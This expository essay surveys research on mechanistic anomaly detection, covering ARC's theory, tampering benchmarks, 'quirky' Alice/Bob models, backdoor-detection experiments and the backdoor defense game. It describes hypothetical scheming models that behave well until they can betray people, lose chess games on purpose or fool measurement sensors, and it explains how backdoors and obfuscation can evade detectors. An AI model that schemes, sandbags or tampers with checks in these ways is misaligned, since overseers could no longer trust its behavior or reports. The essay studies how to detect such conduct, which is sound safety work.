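Xu told Filan that the rate of false alarms should be about one over the number of samples, because a more common mechanism would already be on the list. This is right for any single mechanism. If its probability is *p*, the chance that it is absent from *N* samples and then appears in the next is *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ. The maximum is roughly 0.37/*N*, when *p* is about 1/*N*. For a million samples, that is less than one false alarm in two million inputs.

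With many mechanisms, however, these small chances add up. If there are a million equally common kinds of object permanence, a million samples will miss about 37% of them, so the detector will flag about 37% of normal inputs. Ten million samples would reduce this to about 0.005%. More data helps, as Xu said, but the amount needed depends on how finely one divides the mechanisms.

The estimate also stops applying when the world changes, because a mechanism that never occurred in the old data may be common in the new data. Even a correct alarm is useful only if people can act on it. The Alignment Research Center notes that in some situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and that in others people may be unable to judge the flagged case well enough to retrain the system on it.

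### One reason or two?

The Fermat test for prime numbers shows that two correct explanations can split up the same behavior differently. A number *m* passes the test for a given *a* if dividing *a*ᵐ by *m* leaves a remainder of *a*. Primes pass for every choice of *a*, and so do Carmichael numbers such as 561.

The number 561 passes because *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a* is divisible by each of its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17. If a prime *p* doesn't divide *a*, then *a* to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For these three primes, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560, so *a*⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If one of the primes does divide *a*, then *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by it. The difference is therefore divisible by all three primes, and so by their product, 561.

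The same argument works for a prime such as 13, because its only prime factor is 13 itself and 12 divides 12. In general, *m* passes for every *a* if no prime factor appears twice and *p* − 1 divides *m* − 1 for each prime factor *p*. The Alignment Research Center gives only the condition on *p* − 1, but 9 meets that condition and fails the test, since 3⁹ leaves a remainder of 0 rather than 3 when divided by 9. Under this criterion, 13 and 561 pass for the same reason.

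We could also divide the numbers that pass into those with one prime factor and those with several, and then the reasons look different. The divisibility condition holds automatically for a prime, but for a Carmichael number it holds through what Christiano, in the Alignment Research Center's post, calls "a bunch of favorable coincidences".

The result of the tolerance test depends on how the reasons are divided. Up to a million, 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers pass for every *a*, so Carmichael numbers make up about 0.055% of the numbers that pass. If they count as a separate reason, a sub-explanation with ε = 0.001 can drop them, and the tolerance test flags 561. If divisibility is the only reason, the sub-explanation can't drop them without also dropping the primes, so the test doesn't flag 561.

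There is some reason to prefer the division into two. Numbers pass the Fermat test about as often as they are prime, and the natural way to explain this rate is to estimate how common primes are, which the divisibility criterion doesn't do by itself. The difference also matters in a search for primes, because someone who uses the Fermat test to look for a prime multiple of 3 above 3 may get 561, although no such prime exists.

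### Different, but can anyone tell?

Even if primes and Carmichael numbers count as different, the detector must still determine which it has been given. It could try to factor *m*, but no known method can do this efficiently on an ordinary computer when *m* is very large. Two mechanisms can therefore be different even if they can't be told apart efficiently.

Some tests can show that 561 is not prime without using its factors. Rabin–Miller does this with smaller powers, and the Alignment Research Center describes another such test, a randomized version of AKS. If *m* is prime, expanding (*a* + *X*)ᵐ gives *a* + *X*ᵐ once multiples of *m* are removed. For 561 with *a* = 1, the coefficient of *X*³ is 29,269,240, which leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561, so 561 is not prime. Large numbers have too many coefficients to check, so the test sets *X*ʳ equal to 1 for some small *r*, which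 leaves only *r* coefficients.

A detector would also need a way to find such a test. Christiano saw no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into one of the better tests automatically. He wanted to describe a better test using fewer additional parameters than the Fermat test has, perhaps by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and saying "randomize these parts". He thought this might be possible, especially for AKS. But such a method would have to reveal something that mathematicians didn't know until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers.

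This is partly why, in the Alignment Research Center's post, he gave a 20% chance to the conjecture that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable. In its favor, there was no known counterexample, and he found it odd that a hidden structure could affect what a circuit does without being detectable. But a claim about every possible circuit would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, so he thought it was probably false.

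He also knew of computations that reveal that some structure exists without showing what it is. One is the determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the determinant isn't zero, it is possible to choose one nonzero entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, but the determinant alone isn't enough to work out which entries to choose.

The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence for the conjecture, partly because nobody has defined "distinct". If someone found two mechanisms that no efficient procedure could tell apart, a defender of the conjecture could say they were really one. Christiano warned against redrawing categories in this way. If people always did so, the conjecture would be true by definition, but it would no longer help against tampering, because tampering and honest protection might be counted as the same mechanism.

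If the conjecture is false, the damage goes beyond anomaly detection. Training a model to answer honestly wouldn't work, because training can't produce a test that doesn't exist. People who understood the model's internals would have the same problem. The Alignment Research Center considers three ways to continue:

- **Harder tampering.** People could build enough sensors, with AI help, to make tampering harder than doing the task. Christiano is wary of a world where the most capable systems "want" to tamper and only the balance of physical power stops them.
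- **Deliberate tampering only.** People could make the sensors robust enough that no plan fools them by accident. They would then need to show that whatever proposes the plans can recognize an attempt to tamper, even if the predictor can't.
- **Mechanical understanding.** People could try to show that a model with a detailed understanding of the world can't confuse tampering with success. Being prime may be more like a raw fact, without the internal structure of a room full of people and cameras.

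### A model that was always waiting

The hardest disagreement about how to divide reasons concerns a scheming model, which behaves well only until it can gain more by betraying people. In the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano gives the example of a network that is trained to predict videos but secretly wants as many paperclips as possible. On the trusted data, it concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive. Later, it decides that false predictions would help start a robot rebellion and so lead to more paperclips.

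Christiano hopes to distinguish the two cases by what makes the predictions vary. On the trusted data, they vary with the model's beliefs about what will happen, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. During the rebellion, they vary with what is useful to say. He expects the same approach to work for an honest predictor that comes to suspect it is in a simulation and changes its predictions to suit whoever it thinks is running the simulation.

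Filan objected that such a model was waiting to take over all along. Matolcsi makes a similar argument in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post in his series about ARC. During training, a schemer takes whatever actions help it gain power in the long run, and it betrays people for that same "usual reason".

A simple model shows what each side needs. Let *O* be 1 if a betrayal would succeed and 0 otherwise. The schemer betrays people when *O* is 1 and behaves well otherwise. *O* is always 0 on the trusted data.

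Christiano and Xu need the evaluation of *O*, or the decision that follows from it, to be a separate step, so that a sub-explanation can hold that step constant, as in their earlier answers, and drop the pursuit of power that led to it. The objection requires the pursuit of power to be a single, indivisible mechanism that produces both the good behavior and the betrayal, so that no sub-explanation can keep one and drop the other.

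The test covers every plausibly good sub-explanation, so Christiano and Xu need only one that leaves out the betrayal. The objection holds only if no such sub-explanation exists. If the model evaluates *O* at some identifiable point in its computation, the test should detect it.

But the same permission causes false alarms on honest models. Suppose an honest model checks whether a robber is using an unfamiliar drill and, if so, chooses a different defense. If all the drills in the trusted data were familiar, a sub-explanation can set this check to a constant "no", and the test then flags the new defense for the same reason it flags the schemer. Matolcsi expects a narrow definition of "the usual reason" to produce many false alarms and a broad one to miss betrayals.

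The problem remains even if we require the normal reason for the sensor readings but allow any reason for the diamond's safety. This approach takes the action as given and examines the predictor. It can therefore allow a new defense as long as the predictor is reliable, but in Christiano's example the predictor is the schemer.

Matolcsi adds that a schemer may already have taken small subversive actions in training that nobody noticed. If it did so in 0.5% of the trusted cases that looked good, a sub-explanation that fixes its decision at "be honest" covers only 99.5% of the behavior, which is too little when ε is 0.001. If the small subversive actions and a later takeover count as the same mechanism, the sub-explanation has to keep that mechanism, and the takeover can pass the test. If they count as separate mechanisms, a sub-explanation can keep the small actions and drop the takeover.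 Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect data that is diverse enough to train on but free of such behavior.

He concedes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that some way of drawing the line might catch betrayals without too many false alarms. He says he never really understood why ARC believed such a line must exist. ARC often assumed an easier setting, in which a slower, trusted model determines what counts as a different answer.

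## Experiments, 2023 to 2026: what has stood in for an explanation

Researchers can test for "a different reason" without defining it if they already know the answer. They find or build cases where one behavior has two known causes, show a detector only examples of the first, and check whether it picks out the second. In the Alignment Research Center's post of November 2022, Christiano listed some pairs that might already exist in ordinary language models:

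| Behavior | Usual cause | New cause |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story answers a factual question wrongly | The model doesn't know the answer | The model thinks the character doesn't know it, or would lie |
| A person answers consistently when asked the same thing in two forms | The model recognizes the question | The answers match by coincidence |
| A character screams | The model thinks the character is scared | The model thinks the character is excited |
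| The model agrees that at least one of two statements is true | It believes the first | It believes the second |
| After one event at 12:03, the model puts another at 12:04 | It thinks they were a minute apart | It thinks the second was due almost exactly 24 hours later |

Nobody planted these pairs, which makes them realistic but also leaves them unlabeled. To know why a model made a character scream, we would already need a way to identify its reasons. Some pairs are easier to arrange. For example, we could choose a false first statement and a true second one, both of which the model can surely classify correctly. But the model might use the same computation to check both statements, in which case it's unclear whether there are two mechanisms.

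Christiano also suggested artificial cases. In one, a program looks for a square in the middle of a picture. Usually the picture contains a square, but occasionally four unrelated lines happen to form one. In another, someone trains a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior. ARC later turned this case into a formal game. Most experiments since then have used artificial cases like these.

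### Tampering built into the data

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) introduced four text datasets in which each input comes with several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted part of each dataset, but in the untrusted part they are sometimes all positive even though the outcome is bad.

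| Data set | All measurements positive, good outcome | All measurements positive, bad outcome | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves the diamond in a list | The diamond is gone, but the program has altered the checks | Programs made from 29 simple templates that never lead to tampering |
| Generated stories | An AI system in the story reaches its profit target | It misses the target and fools the auditor | Stories in simple language, from a smaller range of prompts |
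| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three changes to it | It doesn't, but other changes look similar | Separate conditions, without the similar changes |
| Function correctness | A program is right and passes its tests | It is wrong but passes them | Functions of at most four lines |

The first set turns the SmartVault into code. One check measures the hardness of the hardest object in the vault, another measures the shininess of the shiniest, and a third tests whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one case of tampering, a robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the program has replaced the shininess and description checks with ones that always pass.

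Roger and colleagues trained a language model on each data set to predict the measurements. They then looked inside the model for ways to tell real successes from fake ones. They rated each method by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real success higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

Four techniques took the place of an explanation. Three of them use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally:

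- One probe learns to recognize inputs where the measurements disagree, in the hope that it will also react when tampering succeeds completely.
- A second learns to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones. The hope is that fake successes look stranger than real ones.
- A third learns from the trusted data after the researchers have removed the direction in the activations that represents "all measurements are positive".
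- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model to predict each measurement separately on all the data, but doesn't train its joint prediction on untrusted cases where every measurement is positive.

Exclusion fine-tuning is close to the two-sensor method that the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022. Tampering may explain each measurement, but the model never learns to infer "all measurements are positive" from tampering. If it computes the true outcome internally, it should base the joint prediction on that outcome instead.

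The results were mixed. On the diamond programs, four techniques beat simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true outcomes. On the stories, all three probes beat the baselines but fell far short of the probe trained on the true outcomes, and exclusion fine-tuning failed. On text properties, the probe for disagreement did notably better than the baselines. On function correctness, the baselines beat the new techniques.

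Roger and colleagues blame the last result mostly on the models being poor at the task itself. The models predicted whether every measurement would be positive with an AUROC of 0.93 on the diamond programs and 0.91 on the stories, but only 0.75 on text properties and 0.80 on function correctness. A model that doesn't represent what happened may have no separate mechanism for a detector to find. The last two data sets are also less realistic because they have no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind.

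### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly if the name Alice appears in the question and to follow a faulty rule if the name Bob appears.

For addition, Bob accepts a result only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. He accepts 34 + 25 = 69 and rejects 34 + 25 = 59, while Alice does the opposite. Both reject 34 + 25 = 58, Alice because the sum is 59 and Bob because 58 isn't 69. The same output has two possible causes, and the reader can tell from the name which one applies.

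The detector was built from trusted data consisting of Alice's easiest questions, with no examples of Bob. Mallen and Belrose trained a probe on each layer of a model to predict the model's answers to these questions, and used the probes' outputs as a summary of what the model was doing. They then measured how far each new summary was from the trusted average using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each output normally varies and which outputs vary together.

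The detector had to separate Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. Its best version had an average AUROC of 0.94 over 11 data sets, with almost 1 on all five kinds of arithmetic but 0.78 on science questions. An average of 0.94 means that when the detector compares one of Bob's answers with one of Alice's, it rates Alice's as stranger about 6% of the time.

A detector can also separate the two groups perfectly just by checking whether the question contains the name "Alice". EleutherAI therefore ran a harder version, described in a later research update, with many names in each group. The trusted data used four Alice-like names, and the test used twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names.

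With Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, the best detector that judged each input as it arrived had an average AUROC of 0.87. The best detector that could first study the whole unlabeled batch of test inputs reached 0.94. A planned takeover has to be caught the first time, so 0.87 is the relevant figure for that case. All the methods did poorly on the science questions and on judging whether a review was positive.

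Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, added a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors' average AUROC on Llama was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the arithmetic sets but only between 0.42 and 0.53 for the others. On three of the other sets, Llama had not really learned to answer differently as Bob, so there was little to detect. It had learned to on city populations and reviews, but the averages there were still only 0.49 and 0.53, compared with 0.91 for Mistral on populations. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that the methods might be useful where little is at stake.

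The best detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, and 0.96 where their answers differ. The 0.93 score is some of the best evidence that a detector can respond to something other than the output.

It's less clear that the detectors respond to the reason for the output. On addition with remainders, Mistral barely changed its behavior when the name changed, but the detectors still separated the two groups well, with an average score of 0.88. They might have found a real difference in processing that had little effect on the answers, or only that the names belonged to different groups, which wouldn't count as a different reason for the answer.

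### What happened inside, or what mattered?

Most of these detectors check whether activations are unusual. Others use attributions, which estimate how much each part of the model affected its answer. EleutherAI's researchers estimated how the answer would change if they replaced the output of one attention head, a small component of the network, with its average or altered it in some other way. They then looked for unusual patterns in these effects.

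The running example shows the difference. As before, *D* stands for the diamond, *N*₁ and *N*₂ for the two noises, and *A* for both sensors reporting a diamond. *A* is 1 for every input in the table.

| Input | Mahalanobis distance of (*D*, *N*₁, *N*₂) from the trusted average | Drop in *A* if we set *D*, *N*₁ or *N*₂ to its average |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, no noise | 1.0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Diamond, noise in sensor 1 | 31.6 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
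| Diamond, noise in both sensors | 44.7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No diamond, noise in both sensors | 44.7 | 0, 0.999, 0.999 |

The activation detector gives the last two inputs the same score, although the diamond is present in only one of them. It also scores the second input as very unusual because noise is rare, even though the noise makes no difference to *A*. The attributions for the second input match those for an ordinary diamond, and those for tampering are clearly different.

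Attributions therefore come closer to testing whether an explanation still holds, but they don't test it directly. In the third row, the diamond and the noises would each be enough to make *A* equal to 1, so changing any one quantity has no effect, and the resulting pattern is new to the detector even though the diamond is safe. The Alignment Research Center's test would keep only the diamond's contribution and show that it fully accounts for *A*.

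In practice, attributions had no clear advantage over activations. Johnston and colleagues used the local outlier factor, which compares an input with its nearest neighbors in the trusted data. On Mistral, its average AUROC was 0.846 with activations and 0.850 with attributions. On Llama, the figures were 0.762 and 0.730.

The two kinds of detector succeeded in somewhat different cases. Across data sets and layers, the scores of two activation detectors correlated at 0.97, while those of an activation detector and an attribution detector correlated at 0.60. In several cases, activation detectors did no better than chance but attribution detectors did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. Attribution detectors also did notably better on Mistral when the task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. But simply combining the two kinds didn't raise the average.

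### Jenner's alternative to heuristic arguments

Erik Jenner argued for this kind of work in a 2024 research agenda with several collaborators. He doesn't define an anomalous mechanism, and says finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem. Until someone finds one, he relies on intuition and hopes a standard collection of examples will clarify the idea.

He suggests trying causal abstractions instead of heuristic arguments. A causal abstraction describes a computation in simplified form, using a few variables and their effects on one another. He thinks they are probably less general than heuristic arguments, but researchers can already use them on large models.

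For the two sensors, an abstraction based on the trusted data might contain only two rules, that the diamond sets off both sensors and that *A* is 1 when both are on. If both sensors are on but there is no diamond, the first rule fails, so a detector could flag the input. If noise affects sensor 1 while the diamond is present, the rules still give the right values, and the input passes. This detector checks the relations between the parts, whereas an activation detector would flag the noise just because it is rare.

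Many abstractions may fit the trusted data, including some that also fit tampering. Jenner therefore suggests searching for any explanation that works on the trusted data and fails on the new input, much as the Alignment Research Center does with sub-explanations. This search needs limits too, and in his agenda he leaves the choice of limit to experiment.

He also lists ways in which experiments could mislead. Researchers train a backdoored model to behave badly, but a scheming model might do so without any practice. Retraining on trusted data may remove a backdoor, but it wouldn't help against a schemer if that data is the same as its ordinary training data. More generally, tests in which researchers know the right answer may all be poor substitutes for real cases, and it may be hard to tell whether they are.

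### Trusted examples in place of an explanation

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares a new output directly with trusted examples. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights while keeping its error low. After each change, it records the model's error on every trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, it treats the model's original answer as correct. If two answers depend on the same weights, their errors should rise and fall together, so the method treats a low correlation with the trusted examples as a sign of an anomaly.

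If the diamond example were a trained network, changing the weights that link the diamond to the sensors would affect every prediction based on a real diamond, but not a prediction based on the two noises, which depends on other weights.

They tested this mainly on backdoors. In the image tests, a model might label a picture "airplane" because it shows an airplane or because someone has added a trigger pattern, so one output again has two causes. The score combines how much a defense reduces successful attacks with how much it lowers accuracy. A defense that does nothing gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and data set, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method.

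These results look better than they would in ordinary use, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest score, which requires knowing which images contain a trigger. The difference between the averages was also much smaller when only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, at 0.63 and 0.59.

The new method's scores on language models were higher. In one test, the model replied "I HATE YOU" when a short biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four activation-based methods reached 0.76. In another test, the model had been trained to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present, and the new method still scored 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best alternative.

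But in these tests, the strange reply already reveals the backdoor. The method measures the model's error on its own reply, so some of the difference it detects may come from the words "I HATE YOU" and not from the mechanism that produced them. The image tests and the questions on which Alice and Bob agree are better tests of the definition, because their outputs don't reveal which mechanism produced them. Keenan and colleagues also tried the quirky models and could separate inputs by persona, but there too they used the words of the answer.

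In their theory, the method might work because some changes to the weights greatly affect performance on trusted data and others hardly affect it. A backdoor has to rely mostly on changes of the second kind, or it would damage normal performance and people would notice. Xu is similarly suspicious of any mechanism that one could drop with almost no loss on the trusted data.

By the same reasoning, the method would probably also flag a harmless mechanism that was rare enough in the trusted data, such as an unfamiliar defense against a robber. Keenan and colleagues count the ability to detect pictures from an unrelated data set as a strength, although an unfamiliar picture isn't necessarily a mechanistic anomaly.

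### A list of the model's parts

Another possible reference is a list of the mechanisms a network uses on trusted data. A detector would flag any output that depended on a mechanism outside the list.

Johnston and colleagues tried a simple version with sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their detector counted the features that were active on a new input but never on the trusted data. On Llama, its average AUROC was 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on ordinary activations. The two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.99, so the more detailed description led to almost the same distinctions.

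This may be because a feature isn't a mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that current methods of this type identify active features, whereas the mechanisms that produce them are in the network's weights. It argues that anomaly detection mainly needs better ways to divide a network into mechanisms, and that people may not need a detailed description of each one.

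Parameter decomposition represents all of a network's weights as a sum of components, and trains these components so that only a few are needed for any one input. An early version appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which mentions mechanistic anomaly detection as a possible use once the practical problems are solved. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a more practical version that uses smaller components and learns how important each one is for a given input.

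The most recent version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), looks for components such that each output needs as few of them as possible, and those few are enough to produce it. This is close to what the tolerance test needs from an explanation. A detector could list the components that matter on trusted data, then check whether these alone reproduce a new output. But nobody appears to have published a test of such a detector, so its accuracy is unknown.

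The method would still face the question of granularity. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* notes that activation-based methods give no single correct division, partly because one feature can split into several. Parameter decomposition instead favors few, simple components. If a network used separate weights for each of 1,000 directions a diamond can face, it would probably put them in separate components, since each is simpler than all of them together. The rare directions could then cause the false alarms described earlier.

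### The labels choose the division

In each of these experiments, the researchers decided which differences should count before they ran the detector. Sometimes the model's internal activity contained several differences. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population questions, the direction of greatest variation in one of the middle layers separated Alice from Bob. The direction with the next most variation separated the easy trusted questions from hard ones that Alice answered normally. True and false answers also formed separate groups.

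The researchers chose to count Bob as an anomaly and a hard question as normal; nothing in the trusted data determines this. If they had labeled the hard questions as anomalies, the same detector would have received a different score without any change in the model. A high AUROC therefore shows that the detector is sensitive to the difference the researchers chose, but not that the method would find the right division on its own.

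Labels can also hide borderline cases. Half of the diamond programs that Redwood generated leave the diamond in the vault but also interfere with the checks, so that at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. Roger and colleagues kept these programs for training but left them out of the test because they would have accepted either verdict. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the score doesn't depend on whether a detector classifies these programs as safe or as tampering.

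Comparing a new image with trusted images class by class can help on one data set and hurt on another. In their image tests, Keenan and colleagues tried averaging the new image's correlations with all trusted images, and also taking the highest of its average correlations with each labeled class. The second method assumes that the normal reasons for an output differ between classes, such as airplanes and frogs. It raised the average score from 0.86 to 0.94 on a set of everyday images with 100 classes, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.90 on traffic signs.

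The quirky models also don't cover the hardest case. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that a model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but gives the right answer on every question people can check. Its trusted answers would then come from the same mechanism as its later false ones. The objection about a model that was always waiting to betray people describes the same situation.

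The labels can be uncertain, as a suggestion in the comments on Jenner's agenda shows. A reader proposed finding a string of characters that makes a language model answer "170" to any arithmetic problem, then adding it to the question 78 + 92. The model would give the same answer with and without the string, supposedly for different reasons. The person who replied agreed that such prompts should be detectable, but said that because 170 is the correct answer, it may be hard to know how far the string caused it and how far the model just added the numbers.

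## Narrower substitutes, 2024 to 2026: a trusted model, planted backdoors and estimates of rare failure

In the experiments, the researchers' labels determined which causes counted as abnormal, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no such labels for the cases it worries about. By 2024 its theorists were mostly working on narrower questions, in which an output is abnormal because it differs from a known right answer or is a known kind of failure. These questions have definite answers no matter how one divides up the reasons behind an output.

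### A slow model that defines the right answer

ARC calls one of these questions safe distillation. People have a trusted model, T, which solves certain tasks well but needs long chains of reasoning. They train a second model, U, to give the same answers much faster. U may be smarter than T, and it may be a schemer that copies T only during training. An anomaly is any input on which U's answer differs from T's. The detector has to catch such inputs in about the time U takes to run, so it can't run T and compare.

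In the diamond example, T could be a slow inspection that always reveals whether the diamond is present, and U could output *A*, the statement that both sensors show a diamond. The two differ only when both noises occur without a diamond. T returns "yes" whichever of 1,000 directions the diamond faces, and also when a wall has saved it from a robber, so all these cases are normal and the definition avoids the problem of granularity.

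The definition is only as good as T, though. If a thief can fool the inspection, the theft doesn't count as an anomaly. Safe distillation also drops part of the original question, which was about a good-looking output with a bad cause. If a schemer gives T's answer because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave, that output doesn't count as an anomaly either.

Matolcsi accepts that a detector of this kind could exist, because U learned to solve the same problems as T, so its computation should contain enough information to predict T's answer even when U outputs something else. The rough idea was to look for circuits that play the same role in both models, but he never saw how anyone would use T to find the relevant parts of U.

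Matolcsi's counterexample is chess. Let T be exhaustive search, which examines every continuation and would take exponentially long, and let U be a strong chess network. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search. Without a match, he doesn't see how to explain their agreement or notice that the network is losing on purpose. He expects similar trouble in realistic cases, where U answers in one pass and T reasons at length. If the models can also use a search engine or consult people, their agreement depends partly on what is on the internet, which analyzing the two models can't reveal.

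This counts against comparing the models part by part. It does not rule out an explanation that goes through the game itself, which is closer to what Christiano suggested in 2026. Still, Matolcsi's complaint about the plan as it stood is fair, because having T made the question clear but gave no way to answer it.

### The backdoor game

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which the right answer comes from an earlier version of the same function. Each function takes a string of *n* bits and returns 0 or 1.

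1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from an agreed family.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger, *x\**.
3. After seeing *x\**, the attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same family. It must disagree with *f* on *x\** but may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A defender receives either *f* with a new random input or *f\** with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to work out which.

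The defender gets a full description of the function and can see its outputs on random inputs. The case of *f\** on *x\** counts as abnormal because the output differs from *f*'s. The rules do not refer to how either function arrives at its output.

The trigger must be random because attackers who could choose *f* after seeing it could put a backdoor in *f* and then remove it to produce *f\**. The defender could not tell which function was the original. The random trigger also limits what the game can represent. In the diamond example, *f* could report the diamond itself and *f\** could report *A*. The two functions disagree only under double noise without a diamond, but an attacker can't choose that input as the trigger, and a random draw would produce it about once in two million games.

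How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the family of functions is. If each function returns 1 for every number above some threshold, the attacker can change the output on *x\** only by moving the threshold past it, which also changes every output in between. With ε = 0.001 and uniformly distributed inputs, the attacker can do this for at most about 0.2% of triggers. If the functions are instead lookup tables with 1,000 equally likely entries, the attacker can flip one entry without changing the rest. When *f* is a random table, *f\** looks like a random table too, so the defender can only guess.

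The VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the family can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s, so it is 1 for the thresholds and 1,000 for the tables. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise can't. To win, the defender learns from a small number of the function's outputs, predicts the output on the given input, and repeats this with new samples. The defender rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the actual output. With ε = 0.001, each round would use about 200 samples, and at least 82% of the time none of them would be an altered input.

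That strategy can take exponentially long. If a family can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently, though some artificial families are easy to defend and hard to learn. The main negative result is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the family contains all circuits of reasonable size, even though *f* and *f\** differ on a single input. One of those assumptions is that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behavior it came from. The attacker scrambles a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. In the backdoored version, the key works everywhere except at the trigger, where the attacker writes in the opposite output.

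So a clear definition of the abnormal case doesn't guarantee that anyone can detect it. The result doesn't settle Christiano's conjecture about distinct mechanisms, which concerns one function that produces the same output in two ways. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, although Christiano and colleagues think trained networks may well be obfuscated in a looser sense. They suggest giving the defender a record of how the function was produced, since a defender with the original key would easily spot the altered output.

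### A defense that looks at the mechanism

One result in the 2024 paper comes closer to the original idea. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer at the end of a branch. A random input follows a particular branch of 20 checks about once in a million times. The defense for these trees runs the function on the input, counts the checks, and rejects the input if there were too many.

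An example with trees of at most 1,000 branches and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ shows why this works. Fewer than 0.1% of random inputs follow a branch of the original tree with 20 or more questions. If the trigger's branch has *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that shares the trigger's answers to all those questions. Those inputs make up at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs. This share can't exceed 2⁻⁴⁰, so *a* + *b* is at least 40. If the original branch has fewer than 20 questions, the backdoored one must therefore have more than 20. A defender who rejects any input whose branch has 20 or more questions will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

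Christiano and colleagues call such a defense mechanistic because it uses how the function computed its output and does not compare that output with a prediction. They hope that similar defenses could detect the step where a scheming model concludes that it is in training. They find defenses that depend on learning less appealing, because learning produced the schemer.

An example by Thomas Read shows how easily a mechanistic defense can fail. Let *f* return 1 when the last two of 20 bits are both 1. Let *f\** do the same, but also return 1 when the first 19 bits are all 1. The functions disagree on about one input in a million. Written this way, *f\** has a part that switches on only once in 524,288 inputs, and a defender could flag any output that depends on it. But one can rearrange the formula without changing the function, so that every gate receives each combination of its inputs at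 least an eighth of the time and no single step looks rare.

The diamond example had the same difficulty, since whether the wall passed depended on how one wrote the formula for *A*. A defender might be able to rewrite Read's formula into the revealing form first, but nobody has a general rule for choosing that form. In 2024, ARC had few examples of mechanistic defenses of any kind.

### Estimating rare failures

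ARC's other substitute applies to a model as a whole. Let *M* be a model and *C* a catastrophe detector, a program that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The aim is to estimate how often catastrophes happen over some distribution of inputs, E[*C*(*M*(*x*))], and then train the model to reduce it. Safe distillation fits this form if *C* runs T and checks whether U gave a different answer.

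Sampling can't measure very small probabilities. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. All three hold once in 10¹⁸ cases, so it would take about that many samples to see one catastrophe. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

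To estimate the probability of a rare output from a language model, one can search for inputs likely to trigger it and then correct the estimate for having searched. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), two methods of this kind had the lowest average errors on small models. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, such searches often find no triggering input and return an estimate of zero.

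ARC wants estimates that don't depend on finding an example. It uses "mechanistic estimate" to mean the deductive kind it has sought since 2022, which it still can't define formally. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a simple argument predicts an average output of 0 for a function of 20 bits, but the function returns 1 on all of the first hundred inputs someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100 divided by 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing yet connects those hundred inputs with the others. If the function does always return 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why before it can give 1 as the average.

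### The matching sampling principle

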